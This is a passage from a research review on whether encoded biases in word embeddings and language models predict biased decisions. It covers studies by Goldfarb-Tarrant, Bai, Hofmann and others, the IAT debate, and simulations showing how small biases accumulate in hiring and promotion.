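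The two measures had no relationship that held across tasks and languages. In coreference, they had a moderate positive correlation for one common type of embedding (word2vec) and none for another (fastText). In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was moderately positive when the researchers moved the words within the embedding and moderately negative when they changed the training text. They found no positive correlation overall in Spanish. With unmodified fastText embeddings, the hate speech program was 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with unmodified word2vec embeddings it was 4 points less precise.

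### The same question for language models

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought that more complicated models were unlikely to give a tidier result. Two later studies support them.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), tested 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured encoded bias from internal representations and from word probabilities, using a score much like the typicality score. They measured bias in use in programs that detect abusive comments and in text the models generated. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, in *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022), took seven masked models and made three "debiased" versions of each, giving 28 models in all. The tasks were guessing a person's occupation from a biography, rating how similar two sentences are, and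 judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Comparison | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, toxicity and sentiment | −0.58 | 0.73 |
| Cao and colleagues, stereotypes | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| Kaneko and colleagues, encoded bias before task training | −0.20 | 0.53 |
| Kaneko and colleagues, encoded bias after task training | −0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kaneko and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and usually gives smaller values, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.)

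Of the 24 toxicity and sentiment correlations that Cao and colleagues report, 11 are positive and 13 negative. Someone who used the encoded bias of these models to choose the fairest one would often have chosen badly. But Cao and colleagues correlated only how much each model's scores varied between groups, so their analysis ignores whether the same group does badly on both measures. A model hostile to Muslims and a model equally hostile to Christians could have the same variance.

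Kaneko and colleagues also found that task training was one reason for the mismatch. All three debiasing methods lowered the encoded bias, but bias in the occupation and inference tasks tended to rise. In the two models they followed through task training, bias in use grew as training went on, in the debiased versions as well as the originals. The biographies used for training contained about 35,000 masculine words and 21,000 feminine words. The answers that models learn from can also be biased, for example if people have marked "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking". An earlier study by Xisen Jin and others had concluded that debiasing survives this kind of training, but Kaneko and colleagues reply that it tested only one model and two datasets.

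### Measuring the same bias twice

A correlation can be low because encoded bias has little effect, or because the two tests measure different biases. The standard WEAT lists used in the 2020 study cover school subjects and careers in general, while the coreference test covers particular jobs. A model could easily associate physics with men without associating plumbing with them.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), Katô and Miyao therefore repeated the English part of the experiment with words taken from the tasks themselves. For coreference, they used the jobs in the test sentences and the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group, and added a comparison between tweets that sounded white and tweets that sounded African American. They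 created 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

| Task | WEAT with the standard lists | WEAT with words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

In coreference, changing the word lists turned almost no correlation into a very strong one, so "encoded bias doesn't predict behaviour" is too broad a reading of the 2020 results. In hate speech detection, however, matching the words hardly strengthened the correlation. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful on its own, so the task depends on much more than the words WEAT tests. Coreference is closer to what WEAT measures, since it involves linking a pronoun with a job.

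Cao and colleagues similarly replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one of their measures with non-toxic and toxic ones, and its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The increase is impressive, but it seems to rest on only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text. Most of the correlations with toxicity measures rose too, though many were still not statistically significant.

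Orgad and Belinkov found that the text used to measure bias matters as well as the choice of words. They measured how easily gender could be recovered from the internal representations of models trained to guess occupations from biographies. This measurement accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of bias in use when taken on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but only 2.5% when taken on the coreference sentences (r² = 0.025). The models had already been trained for the task, so the result doesn't show that a test before that training would have predicted the bias.

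The reply is right that mismatched tests hid a real link in some cases. But matching the tests requires knowing the task and having its data, and a developer who has both can usually test the finished system directly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues similarly say that testing the application may be no more work than searching for an internal measure that predicts its behaviour. Even a well-matched measure can miss bias in the finished system. Katô and Miyao found that embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still led to a gap of about 0.1 in coreference performance (on a scale from 0 to 1).

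### How much noise can hide

Unreliable tests also weaken correlations, as with the two IATs in Amodio and Devine's study. Charles Spearman's correction formula shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If encoded bias and bias in use have a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.30, or 0.33. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so a researcher would probably report no link.

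Reliabilities this low are plausible. Emotion profiles hardly agreed between the base and large versions of the same model. Delobelle and colleagues measured the gender bias of various sets of occupations using two templates with the same words, "There is the …" and "The … is there". The correlation between the results was slightly negative.

Tests of behaviour are unreliable too. Orgad and Belinkov measured the gender gap in a program's precision for each occupation and correlated it with the share of women in that occupation's training examples. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test biographies and −0.80 or −0.89 after the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women, so the same program's bias seemed to change direction. In Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-2 produced negative text 4.6% of the time at one randomness setting and 15.6% at another.

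According to the formula, noise can shrink a positive correlation toward zero but can't make it negative, so the negative results must come from chance or from something else about the tests. Nor can anyone assume that the true correlation is strong without measuring the reliabilities. Developers have only the noisy score, and a score that correlates at 0.33 with bias in use accounts for about 11% of the variation in that bias. A better test might predict more of it, but the existing one would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a system.

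### Why small biases appear in close decisions

A real bias may also have no visible effect in most cases because the other evidence is too strong. Many programs add up the evidence for an answer in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, and then convert the total into a probability. If a group's name adds 0.1 to the log-odds of rejecting an applicant, for example, it multiplies the odds of rejection by about 1.105.

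| Probability without the bias | Probability with the bias | Extra rejections per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 25 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 1 |

The encoded bias is the same in each row, but its effect is about 25 times larger for borderline applicants than for those with almost no chance. If the program always takes the more probable option instead of choosing at random, most decisions stay the same, but an applicant whose log-odds were just below zero goes from certain acceptance to certain rejection.

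A test made up of easy cases could therefore find no bias in a program that treats borderline applicants unfairly. A test that gives the program little information besides group membership will find far more bias than the program would show with detailed CVs. Many experiments on chat models are of this second kind.

### Chat models that reject stereotypes when asked

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; later version in *PNAS*, 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested whether chat models that do well on ordinary bias tests still make biased choices. GPT-4 had done very well on such tests. When a question gave too little information to answer, it said so 98% of the time, and it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

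The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and three of Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the first task, the model received a list of words and had to write one of two group labels after each. One of GPT-4's answers assigned 14 school subjects to *girl* or *boy*. It gave *girl* five humanities subjects and two sciences, and gave *boy* five sciences and two humanities subjects. The bias score adds the stereotypical share of each group's words and subtracts 1:

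5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means it showed no overall bias, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. GPT-4 scored 1 on another list, pairing all eight pleasant words, such as *joyful* and *superb*, with *white* and all eight unpleasant ones, such as *agony* and *nasty*, with *black*. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

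In the second task, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which of two roles each should get. Given a married couple called Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. It tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for secretarial jobs and candidates with white names for executive ones. The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions. The rest again showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though it was weaker than in the word task. The models tended to favour gay candidates, so not all of the bias was against the usual targets of prejudice.

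Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt to test whether the first predicts the second. When the word score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high. For example, if the chance were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. This is stronger evidence of a link than most earlier studies provide, and it comes from a model that was widely used at the time.

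But with the combined prompt, GPT-4 made its decision in a text that already contained the words it had just assigned. A model that has written *wedding – Julia* may give Julia the wedding workshop just because that matches its earlier answer. Running the tasks in separate conversations would rule out this explanation, but the researchers would then have to compare averages instead of individual pairs of answers.

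Bai and colleagues also report that their word task correlated with GPT-4's decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did. Those embeddings came from a different OpenAI model because GPT-4's internal representations weren't available, so the comparison can't show how well they would have predicted its decisions. The word task is also a kind of behaviour, which makes it closer to bias in use than anything in the WEAT studies.

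The decisions were also close by design, because the two candidates were about equally suitable and the model had to give one of them the worse role. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers had it write a single profile and answer yes or no, but its average rate of saying yes to an unfavourable role was still 0.85 for members of marginalized groups and 0.59 for others. For favourable roles, the rates were 0.97 and 0.93. GPT-4 would apparently give almost anyone a good role, but was less likely to give white people or men a bad one.

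### Feeling or trait?

These results could help show whether a model's emotional associations or its more specific stereotypes predict its decisions. The list of words like *agony* and *joyful* measures only valence, which is how positive or negative an association is. In the matching decision, the model chose which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw a painful subject and which a joyful one, so valence predicts a choice that is also about valence. The list of school subjects measures the content of a stereotype, and so does the decision about who should study science. Because each decision closely resembles its word list, the experiment can't show whether a general negative association would carry over to a decision about something else, such as a job.

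In the word task, which seems to have measured negativity, the models showed no significant bias for Asian and Hispanic names, but they still steered candidates with those names toward lower-status jobs. A test of valence would have missed this bias, which may come from specific associations between groups and jobs. Such associations can exist without any negativity. For body weight, the models showed bias in the word task but no significant bias in their decisions.

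Across the eight models, bias in the word task and bias in decisions did not rise together. Larger models tended to show more bias in the word task but not in their decisions, and the Claude 3 models made the most biased decisions. There is much better evidence that the word task can predict which of GPT-4's answers will be biased than that it can predict which models will be.

### Judging people by their dialect

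In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models, from GPT-2 and RoBERTa to GPT-4, short texts in either African American English or standard American English. They asked the models about the writer without stating anyone's race. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning in both dialects. For example, one text that begins "I be so happy when I wake up" was paired with its translation into standard American English. Any difference in the answers to such a pair must come from the dialect.

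First, the researchers looked at which traits the models associated with each dialect, using adjectives from Katz and Braly's 1933 study of Princeton students and its successors. The top five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked with African American English included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*, which were also all in the students' top five for African Americans in 1933. Most of the models linked the dialect with less favourable traits than people had given African Americans in any of the human studies. But when the researchers asked about African Americans by name, most of the models gave more favourable traits than people had in any of those studies. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every top trait was positive when the researchers named the group and negative when they only used the dialect.

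This matters for emotion profiles because they also name the group. A profile of GPT-4 computed from "Why are African Americans so …?" might be quite positive even if the model treats someone who writes in the dialect badly. As with WEAT and coreference, a measure is more likely to predict behaviour if it uses the same cue as the task.

The models also matched speakers with 84 occupations and, on average, associated speakers of African American English less with these jobs. The occupations they linked least with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, which need a degree, and those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard. They generally associated prestigious jobs less with the dialect. In a separate test on hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke African American English, and more likely to sentence them to death for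 murder.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and conclude that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text adequately explains the results. Individual features such as the "be" in "I be so happy" were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes.

Either valence or trait content could explain the verdicts. The models linked the dialect with *aggressive*, among other traits, so a model might convict a speaker because it associates the dialect with violence. It might also convict because it associates the dialect with bad things in general. Comparing assault trials with tax fraud trials would help distinguish these explanations, since a stereotype about violence should have less effect on the fraud cases.

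The job results are more informative. A general negative association with African American English could explain why the models kept its speakers out of prestigious jobs, but not why they readily matched them with *singer*, *musician* and *comedian*. Those matches fit a familiar stereotype of African Americans as entertainers. The stereotype didn't appear in the trait results, where *musical*, a trait that people in the older studies often chose, was missing from the models' top adjectives for the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues show that the same models have negative associations and make harmful decisions, but the results described here don't test whether the models with the worst trait associations also make the worst decisions.

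### What further training and reasoning change

GPT-4's polite statements about African Americans came partly from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Hofmann and colleagues found that this training widened the gap between the models' statements about the group and their judgements of its dialect, and that using larger models didn't solve the problem either.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues could trace a bias from the training text onwards because they used OLMo, whose developers have published all of that text. They sampled the text for each of 220 occupations and found that only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then collected over three million long-form responses about the same occupations from the pretrained model and two versions with further training, and compared how often each model mentioned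 women.

The pretrained model mentioned women even less than its training text did. After further training, one version mentioned women at close to their real share of the workforce, and the other mentioned women more than men in most occupations. But both still linked women less with manual jobs than with others. The average distance from an even split between men and women fell from 0.35 in the pretrained model to 0.25 in the version that mentioned women more, but in healthcare support jobs it rose from 0.02 to 0.37.

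Further training can change how often a model uses *she* on average while preserving the pattern across jobs. As a simplified example, suppose that a pretrained model uses *she* for 10% of builders and 50% of pharmacists, and that further training multiplies the odds of *she* by 4.5 for every job. The model will now use *she* for 33% of builders and 82% of pharmacists. It still uses *she* much less often for builders than for pharmacists, although the average alone might suggest that the bias had disappeared or reversed. Some of the change in OLMo may also come from the prompts, since the pretrained model completed sentences while the other two answered questions.

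Other biases also partly survive further training. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the pretrained models produced completions that clearly favoured the writer's own group and were negative about outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did.

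Prompting can also affect whether a model recognises its own bias. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly failed to spot the bias in its answers when asked to check them. But in *Could you be wrong*, a 2025 paper on prompts that ask a model to reconsider, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces implicit bias only selectively.

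For these reasons, a single measurement of a pretrained model is a weak guide to the product people eventually use. Thaler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hayate Iso and others on matching CVs with jobs, in which more recent models had less overt gender bias. The chat models in the studies by Bai and by Hofmann are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems, though the methods are still useful.

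### Changing the representation to see what happens

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that an encoded bias *causes* a biased decision. A model might learn from its training text to associate speakers of a dialect with laziness and, separately, with working as cooks. The two associations would appear together across models because they come from the same text, but removing the first would leave the second intact and so wouldn't help job applicants who speak the dialect.

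Swapping the dialect of a text can show that the dialect caused a model's decision, but not which of the model's many associations with the dialect was responsible. To find that out, researchers have to alter a particular representation, keep the input and the rest of the model the same, and see whether the decision changes.

The embedding studies come fairly close to this. When Katô and Miyao moved the words for jobs closer to *he* or *she*, the coreference programs they trained on the altered embeddings became more biased or less biased to match. The researchers made the change themselves, so a shared source in the training text can't explain the match. This is good evidence that an association between a job and a gender can cause errors about pronouns. The evidence is less precise than it could be because some of the embeddings came from altered training text, which may have changed other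 things too.

Kaneko and colleagues also intervened on encoded bias but found the opposite: when they lowered it, bias in use often rose. But a lower score doesn't always mean that an association has gone. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point to earlier work showing that some debiasing methods leave each word with the same neighbours as before. *Nurse* might no longer be close to *she*, for example, but would still be close to *receptionist* and other stereotypically female jobs. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiments, the task training that followed debiasing also changed the whole model, so it is hard to tell what the debiasing itself did.

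A more direct method is *causal mediation analysis*, which Jesse Vig and others applied to GPT-2 in 2020. The researcher runs a model on two versions of a sentence, copies one component's internal values from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. A small change means that the component contributes little to the difference between the two runs. Vig and colleagues found that the word embedding layer had the strongest effect on gender bias of any layer. This locates part of the bias in the model, but the study tested its effect on ordinary text, not on decisions about people.

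The same approach could settle whether feelings or traits matter more in decisions about jobs. A researcher could take a model that recommends worse jobs for speakers of African American English and remove only the difference in valence between the two dialects, leaving the traits as they were. A second run would remove the difference in a trait such as intelligence, and a third would make a random change of the same size, to check that not just any change has the same effect. If the gap in job recommendations closed only in the first run, a general negative association would be producing it, and an emotion profile would be measuring something that affects decisions. If the gap closed only in the second, removing all negative feeling from the model would still leave these applicants with worse jobs.

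## Whether subtle biases have large consequences

An encoded bias that affects a system's decisions may affect them only slightly. If a program shortlists 50% of men and 48% of equally good women, hardly any applicant would notice the bias. Some researchers think biases of this size do serious damage because they affect many people, or affect the same people many times. Others reply that this conclusion relies on untested assumptions. If Choenni and colleagues' phrase "powerful effects of subtle biases" refers to effects on people, whether it is accurate depends largely on which side is right.

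### Three meanings of "subtle"

A bias can be subtle in the sense of being hard to notice, small or indirect, and it can be any one of these without the others. A program that rejected every applicant called Mohammed would have a large bias, but each applicant would see only his own rejection and might think the other applicants were stronger. A barber who puts up a sign charging women 1% more for the same haircut has a small but obvious bias. A police force that accepts only recruits over 180 centimetres tall discriminates indirectly, since the rule doesn't mention sex. But the rule excludes nearly all women, and anyone can read it.

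The word-level biases behind an emotion profile are small and hard to notice. If they affect people at all, they do so indirectly, through someone who reads the output or acts on it. Of these three traits, only small size is a reason to expect little harm. A bias that is hard to notice may well do more harm than an obvious one, because nobody complains about it or corrects it. An indirect bias can do as much damage as a direct one, and it is often harder to say who is responsible.

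### How well the IAT predicts discrimination

The longest argument about small biases concerns the IAT, and whether people whose scores show stronger biases also discriminate more.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.15 between race IATs and measures of discrimination. For IATs about ethnic groups, it was 0.12. Questionnaires that asked people about their attitudes predicted discrimination about as well. The researchers concluded that IATs were poor predictors of every outcome studied except brain activity, for which they had only eight samples.

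A 2009 analysis by Anthony Greenwald and three other psychologists had found a higher correlation for race, 0.24. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) attributes most of the difference to which results each team counted. The 2009 team used only correlations that a theory or the original researchers had predicted, while the 2013 team used any correlation with something that arguably measured discrimination.

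For example, Amodio and Devine measured whether students expected a Black partner to be better at sport than at academic work. The 2013 analysis included the correlation between this expectation and the IAT for feeling, although Amodio and Devine's main argument was that feeling should not predict it. The analysis also included 33 correlations with how people treated or judged *white* people, which averaged about zero. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the correlation for race rose to 0.20.

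They accept that both sets of rules are reasonable. The narrower rules suit a test of a theory, while the broader ones suit an employer or court that wants to know how much an IAT score reveals about discrimination in general.

Both teams had outside interests in the subject. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, a non-profit that develops measures such as the IAT, and three of their critics consulted for a company that provides services for legal uses of research on prejudice.

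Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues later published a larger analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, which used 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. They found an average correlation of 0.10 for the standard IAT, but warn against relying on any single average because the results varied so much. They calculated that 90% of the true correlations in this field should lie between −0.14 and 0.32. So people with stronger implicit biases may discriminate slightly less in some settings, while in others the IAT predicts discrimination moderately well.

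Some of this variation came from study design. The correlation averaged 0.37 in 13 cases where the researchers set out to study this relationship, used a standard IAT with clearly opposed words, compared behaviour toward two groups, and chose a behaviour that closely matched the test. In six cases that did poorly on all of these, it averaged 0.02. The team picked out these small subsets afterwards, so 0.37 may be too high.

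The evidence was generally poor. The median sample was 40 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations of 0.43 or higher. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies should never have taken place.

A later project supports the idea that a bias measure predicts judgments better when it closely matches what is being judged. In *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021) tested white Americans' associations with straight and curly hair, using drawings of the same Black women with each hair type. Participants then judged a real legal case about discrimination against a Black woman's hair. The hair IAT predicted their support for her even after accounting for a general race IAT and what participants openly said about hair. Katô and Miyao found something similar in word embeddings. Their measure of encoded bias predicted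 pronoun errors only when it used the same jobs as the task.

### What a small correlation leaves out

IAT scores account for only 5.6% of the variation in discrimination by the 2009 figure for race, and 2.2% by the 2013 figure. Greenwald and colleagues agree that nobody should use an IAT to label individuals as likely to discriminate. Besides the low correlations, a person's score often changes between sittings, with a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 between first and second scores.

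But these correlations measure how well a test identifies who discriminates, not how much discrimination there is. If every manager in a company marked every woman down by exactly five points, no test of the managers' attitudes could correlate with the size of the deduction, because it would never vary. A low correlation is therefore compatible with a great deal of discrimination or with none.

For a language model, the difference in outcomes between groups is the more useful number. American law has a rough threshold for this, the *four-fifths rule*, under which courts may treat a selection procedure as having an "adverse impact" if members of a protected group succeed less than 80% as often as the comparison group. With two equally large groups, if half of all applicants succeed, the threshold is reached at success rates of 44.4% and 55.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.11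 between group and outcome. If only 10% of applicants succeed, the rates are 8.9% and 11.1%, and the correlation is 0.04.

Greenwald and colleagues use these figures to show that a correlation most psychologists would call small can amount to illegal discrimination. They also cite two experiments with Swedish hiring managers. Arab-Muslim applicants succeeded 67% as often as the comparison group in the first experiment, where the correlation between group and outcome was 0.11, and 59% as often in the second, where it was 0.18.

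This is a good argument against dismissing small correlations in general, but it doesn't defend the IAT. The correlations in the four-fifths rule are between an applicant's group and the outcome, while the disputed ones are between a decision-maker's IAT score and their behaviour. An IAT correlation of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that the people who took the test discriminated more than the law allows.

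### Many people at once

Greenwald and colleagues argue that a small effect matters for society if it applies to many people or repeatedly to the same person. They illustrate the first case with a 1999 report on police stops in 76 New York precincts, where police stopped Black residents at a higher rate than white residents. They assume a correlation of 0.148 between officers' IAT scores and how much more often they stop Black people than white people. They then compare a police force whose officers all score one standard deviation below average with one whose officers all score one standard deviation above. Because the forces' scores differ by two standard deviations, their racial gaps should differ by 2 × 0.148, or about 0.3 standard deviations. In New York, that comes to 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of the total. Using the 2009 correlation instead gives 15,908 stops a year.

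The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes a lot. The correlation comes mostly from laboratory studies, many with students, while the variation in stops is between precincts, which also differ in crime, policing and population. The comparison is also extreme, since only about 16% of officers would score that low in a normal distribution. And the 9,976 stops are an *effect* of implicit bias only if changing officers' associations would change whom they stop, which a correlation can't show.

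In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and his co-authors say that such examples depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". They add that in every analysis, however the researchers coded the data, the IAT explains at most a small part of discriminatory behaviour in controlled laboratory settings.

Greenwald and colleagues use a comparison with medicine to argue that a small correlation can have large consequences. In a large trial, aspirin cut the share of male doctors who had a heart attack from 2.16% to 1.27%. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.035, yet they estimate that aspirin could prevent about 420,000 heart attacks over five years among American men aged 50 or older. That estimate is believable because the trial's researchers assigned aspirin at random, so they knew it had caused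 the difference. Police officers' implicit biases have not been randomly assigned, so a correlation between those biases and officers' behavior does not by itself show that the biases caused the behavior.

Primbs et al. (2022) object more generally that anyone who claims a small effect is consequential needs evidence, or at least an argument that could turn out to be wrong. Otherwise the claim could justify treating every small effect as important.

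Language models make part of this problem easier. A researcher can change only the name on an application and run the model again, so any consistent difference is an effect of the name. If a model shortlists 48% of one group when it would otherwise shortlist 50%, and it screens a million members of that group a year, the bias reduces the number shortlisted by 20,000. It remains uncertain how employers use the shortlists and whether the test applications resemble real ones.

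### The same person, again and again

A small bias can also accumulate when the same person meets it many times. Suppose that a career has eight stages, and that at each one 50% of men and 48% of women go on to the next. The chance of getting through all eight is 0.50⁸ for a man and 0.48⁸ for a woman. Of 100,000 men who start, about 391 reach the end, compared with about 282 of 100,000 women. Women are therefore about 28% less likely to get there:

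(0.48 ÷ 0.50)⁸ = 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72

At each stage, women succeed 96% as often as men, well above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. Over six stages, they succeed only 78% as often, so the process as a whole fails the rule.

Greenwald and colleagues give a similar example. If one group succeeds at an event 99% of the time and another 98%, the correlation between group and outcome in any one event is only 0.04. But after 25 events, about 78% of the first group and 60% of the second will have succeeded every time.

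These calculations assume that the bias has the same direction and size at every stage. If some stages favour women by the same margin, much of the disadvantage disappears:

| Stages biased against women | Stages biased in their favour | Women's chance of reaching the end, compared with men's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 72% |
| 6 | 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% |

Human decision-makers may well be biased in different directions, because one manager prefers men, another prefers women and a third has no preference. If every company uses the same model, the bias is more likely to favor the same group each time.

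But using one model everywhere also weakens the assumption that each stage is a separate decision. If every stage uses the same score from the model and the same pass mark, an applicant who passes once passes every time. The bias then takes effect only once, and women remain 96% as likely as men to succeed. A different harm is that an applicant who falls just short at one company falls short at all of them and has nowhere else to try.

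Selection can also weaken the effect. Women who pass a biased stage had to be slightly better than the men who passed it, which should help them at the next stage if the assessors notice.

### Simulated promotions

In 1996, Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich used a computer simulation of a company with eight levels to test how a small bias accumulates over repeated promotions. They started with equal numbers of men and women, gave employees random performance scores, and promoted the highest scorers as jobs opened up. They then added a small bonus to men's scores, so that gender accounted for 1% of the variation. This put the average man about a fifth of a standard deviation ahead. By the time the company had replaced its original staff, women held 35% of the top-level jobs. When gender accounted for 5% of the variation, they held 29%.

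This is partly because promotion to the top is so selective. If women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation below men's, women are about 85% as likely as men to score in the top half, but only about 62% as likely to score in the top 2%. A small bias in scores can therefore make a large difference to who gets a scarce job, even in a single round. Any model that ranks hundreds of applicants for one vacancy is this selective.

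Later work shows how much the result depends on the design of the simulated company. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) simulated companies with about 760, 3,600 and 27,500 managers. Smaller companies tended to have more women at the upper levels because managers faced fewer rounds of competition on the way up. Even a 5% bias alone did not reduce the share of women in the upper levels to 17%, the researchers' target.

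Other causes had to contribute, such as the division between "line" jobs, which run the main business and tend to lead to the top, and "staff" jobs in supporting departments. In the simulations, this division alone reduced the share of female chief executives to 25–30%. Combined with a 5% bias, it reduced the share to 5% in large companies, 8% in medium ones and 10% in small ones. If these simulations are realistic, a small bias matters most where something else already holds a group back.

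Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reran the 1996 simulation and found that men's advantage takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to build up. The advantage also depends on the bias staying constant and on employees leaving at random and at a low rate. When the researchers linked leaving more closely to performance, the bias had less effect. Small differences in the spread of men's and women's scores could often matter more than a difference in their averages. Two of the three researchers had also criticised the IAT, but their results support the original simulation's main finding that a constant small bias can accumulate into a large disparity. However, few real companies may keep the other conditions stable for that long.

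### Feelings predict discrimination better than stereotypes

Choenni and colleagues deny in the first half of their sentence that strong emotions are evidence of stereotypes. Research on people suggests that this does not make such emotions matter less.

Cara Talaska, Susan Fiske and Shelly Chaiken combined 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination in 2008. They found that emotional prejudice, meaning what people feel toward a group, was about twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. Feelings were related to both observed and self-reported discrimination, while stereotypes were related only to self-reported discrimination. So someone's disgust at a group may be a good reason to expect them to avoid its members, even if we don't know what they believe about it. *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?* describes other research with similar findings,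 including a study in which feelings toward national, ethnic and religious groups predicted more consistently than stereotypes how much distance people wanted from those groups.

The result is limited because the 57 studies concern race, and most measured feelings and behaviour without changing either. Some looked only at how people treated another racial group, not their own, so a hostile person's rudeness to everyone would look like evidence that prejudice leads to discrimination.

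Later analyses agree for what people openly report. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.15 for explicit attitudes and 0.08 for explicit stereotypes. Results for implicit measures are mixed. Oswald and colleagues expected stereotype IATs to predict well how people judge others, but found a correlation of 0.03, against 0.16 for attitude IATs. With more data, Kurdi and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. In Amodio and Devine's small experiments, the stereotype test better predicted judgements about a person's traits. Feelings probably outperform stereotypes most clearly in predicting behaviour that is itself emotional, such as avoiding or attacking someone.

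The 57 studies found that emotions predict discrimination twice as well as stereotypes do in people, but the same can't be assumed of a model's decisions. Disgust gives a person an urge to get away, which can lead to discrimination without any belief about the group, while a model's disgust score is only a count of words. The studies also compared people with one another and found that those who feel more disgust tend to discriminate more. This is little evidence of how the associations inside a single model combine to produce an answer.

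Bai and colleagues' results for Asian and Hispanic names suggest that a model that recommends jobs may rely more on its associations between groups and occupations than on its associations between groups and emotions. Removing words of disgust from the model might not help applicants with these names.

The human finding is more relevant to people who read what a model writes, because they have feelings that loaded words might change. In Angela Bahns's experiments, adults who repeatedly saw a country's name beside unpleasant pictures came to see its emigrants as more threatening. Repeatedly reading text that places a group near unpleasant words could have the same effect, even if no sentence contains a stereotype. No experiment described here has tested this with text from a language model.

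### People who learn from a biased system

In 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants in all, that tested whether people pick up biases from AI. In one, people looked at sets of 12 faces, each somewhere between sad and happy, and judged whether the set was more sad or more happy on average. The sets were evenly balanced, but the first group answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and the program answered "more sad" about 65% of the time.

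The program had learned that "sad" was the safer guess when a set was hard to judge, so it exaggerated a bias that was barely visible in its training data. New participants then did the task and saw the program's answer after giving their own. They often changed their answers to match, and over time their first answers also became more biased toward "sad". People who saw another person's answers, rather than the program's, did not become more biased. Many participants underestimated how much the program influenced them.

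This is a clear case of a small, hard-to-notice bias having a larger effect. The bias reached the later participants indirectly, through a program trained on other people's judgements. If the next program had been trained on their answers, the bias might have grown again. In a different task, however, people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate themselves.

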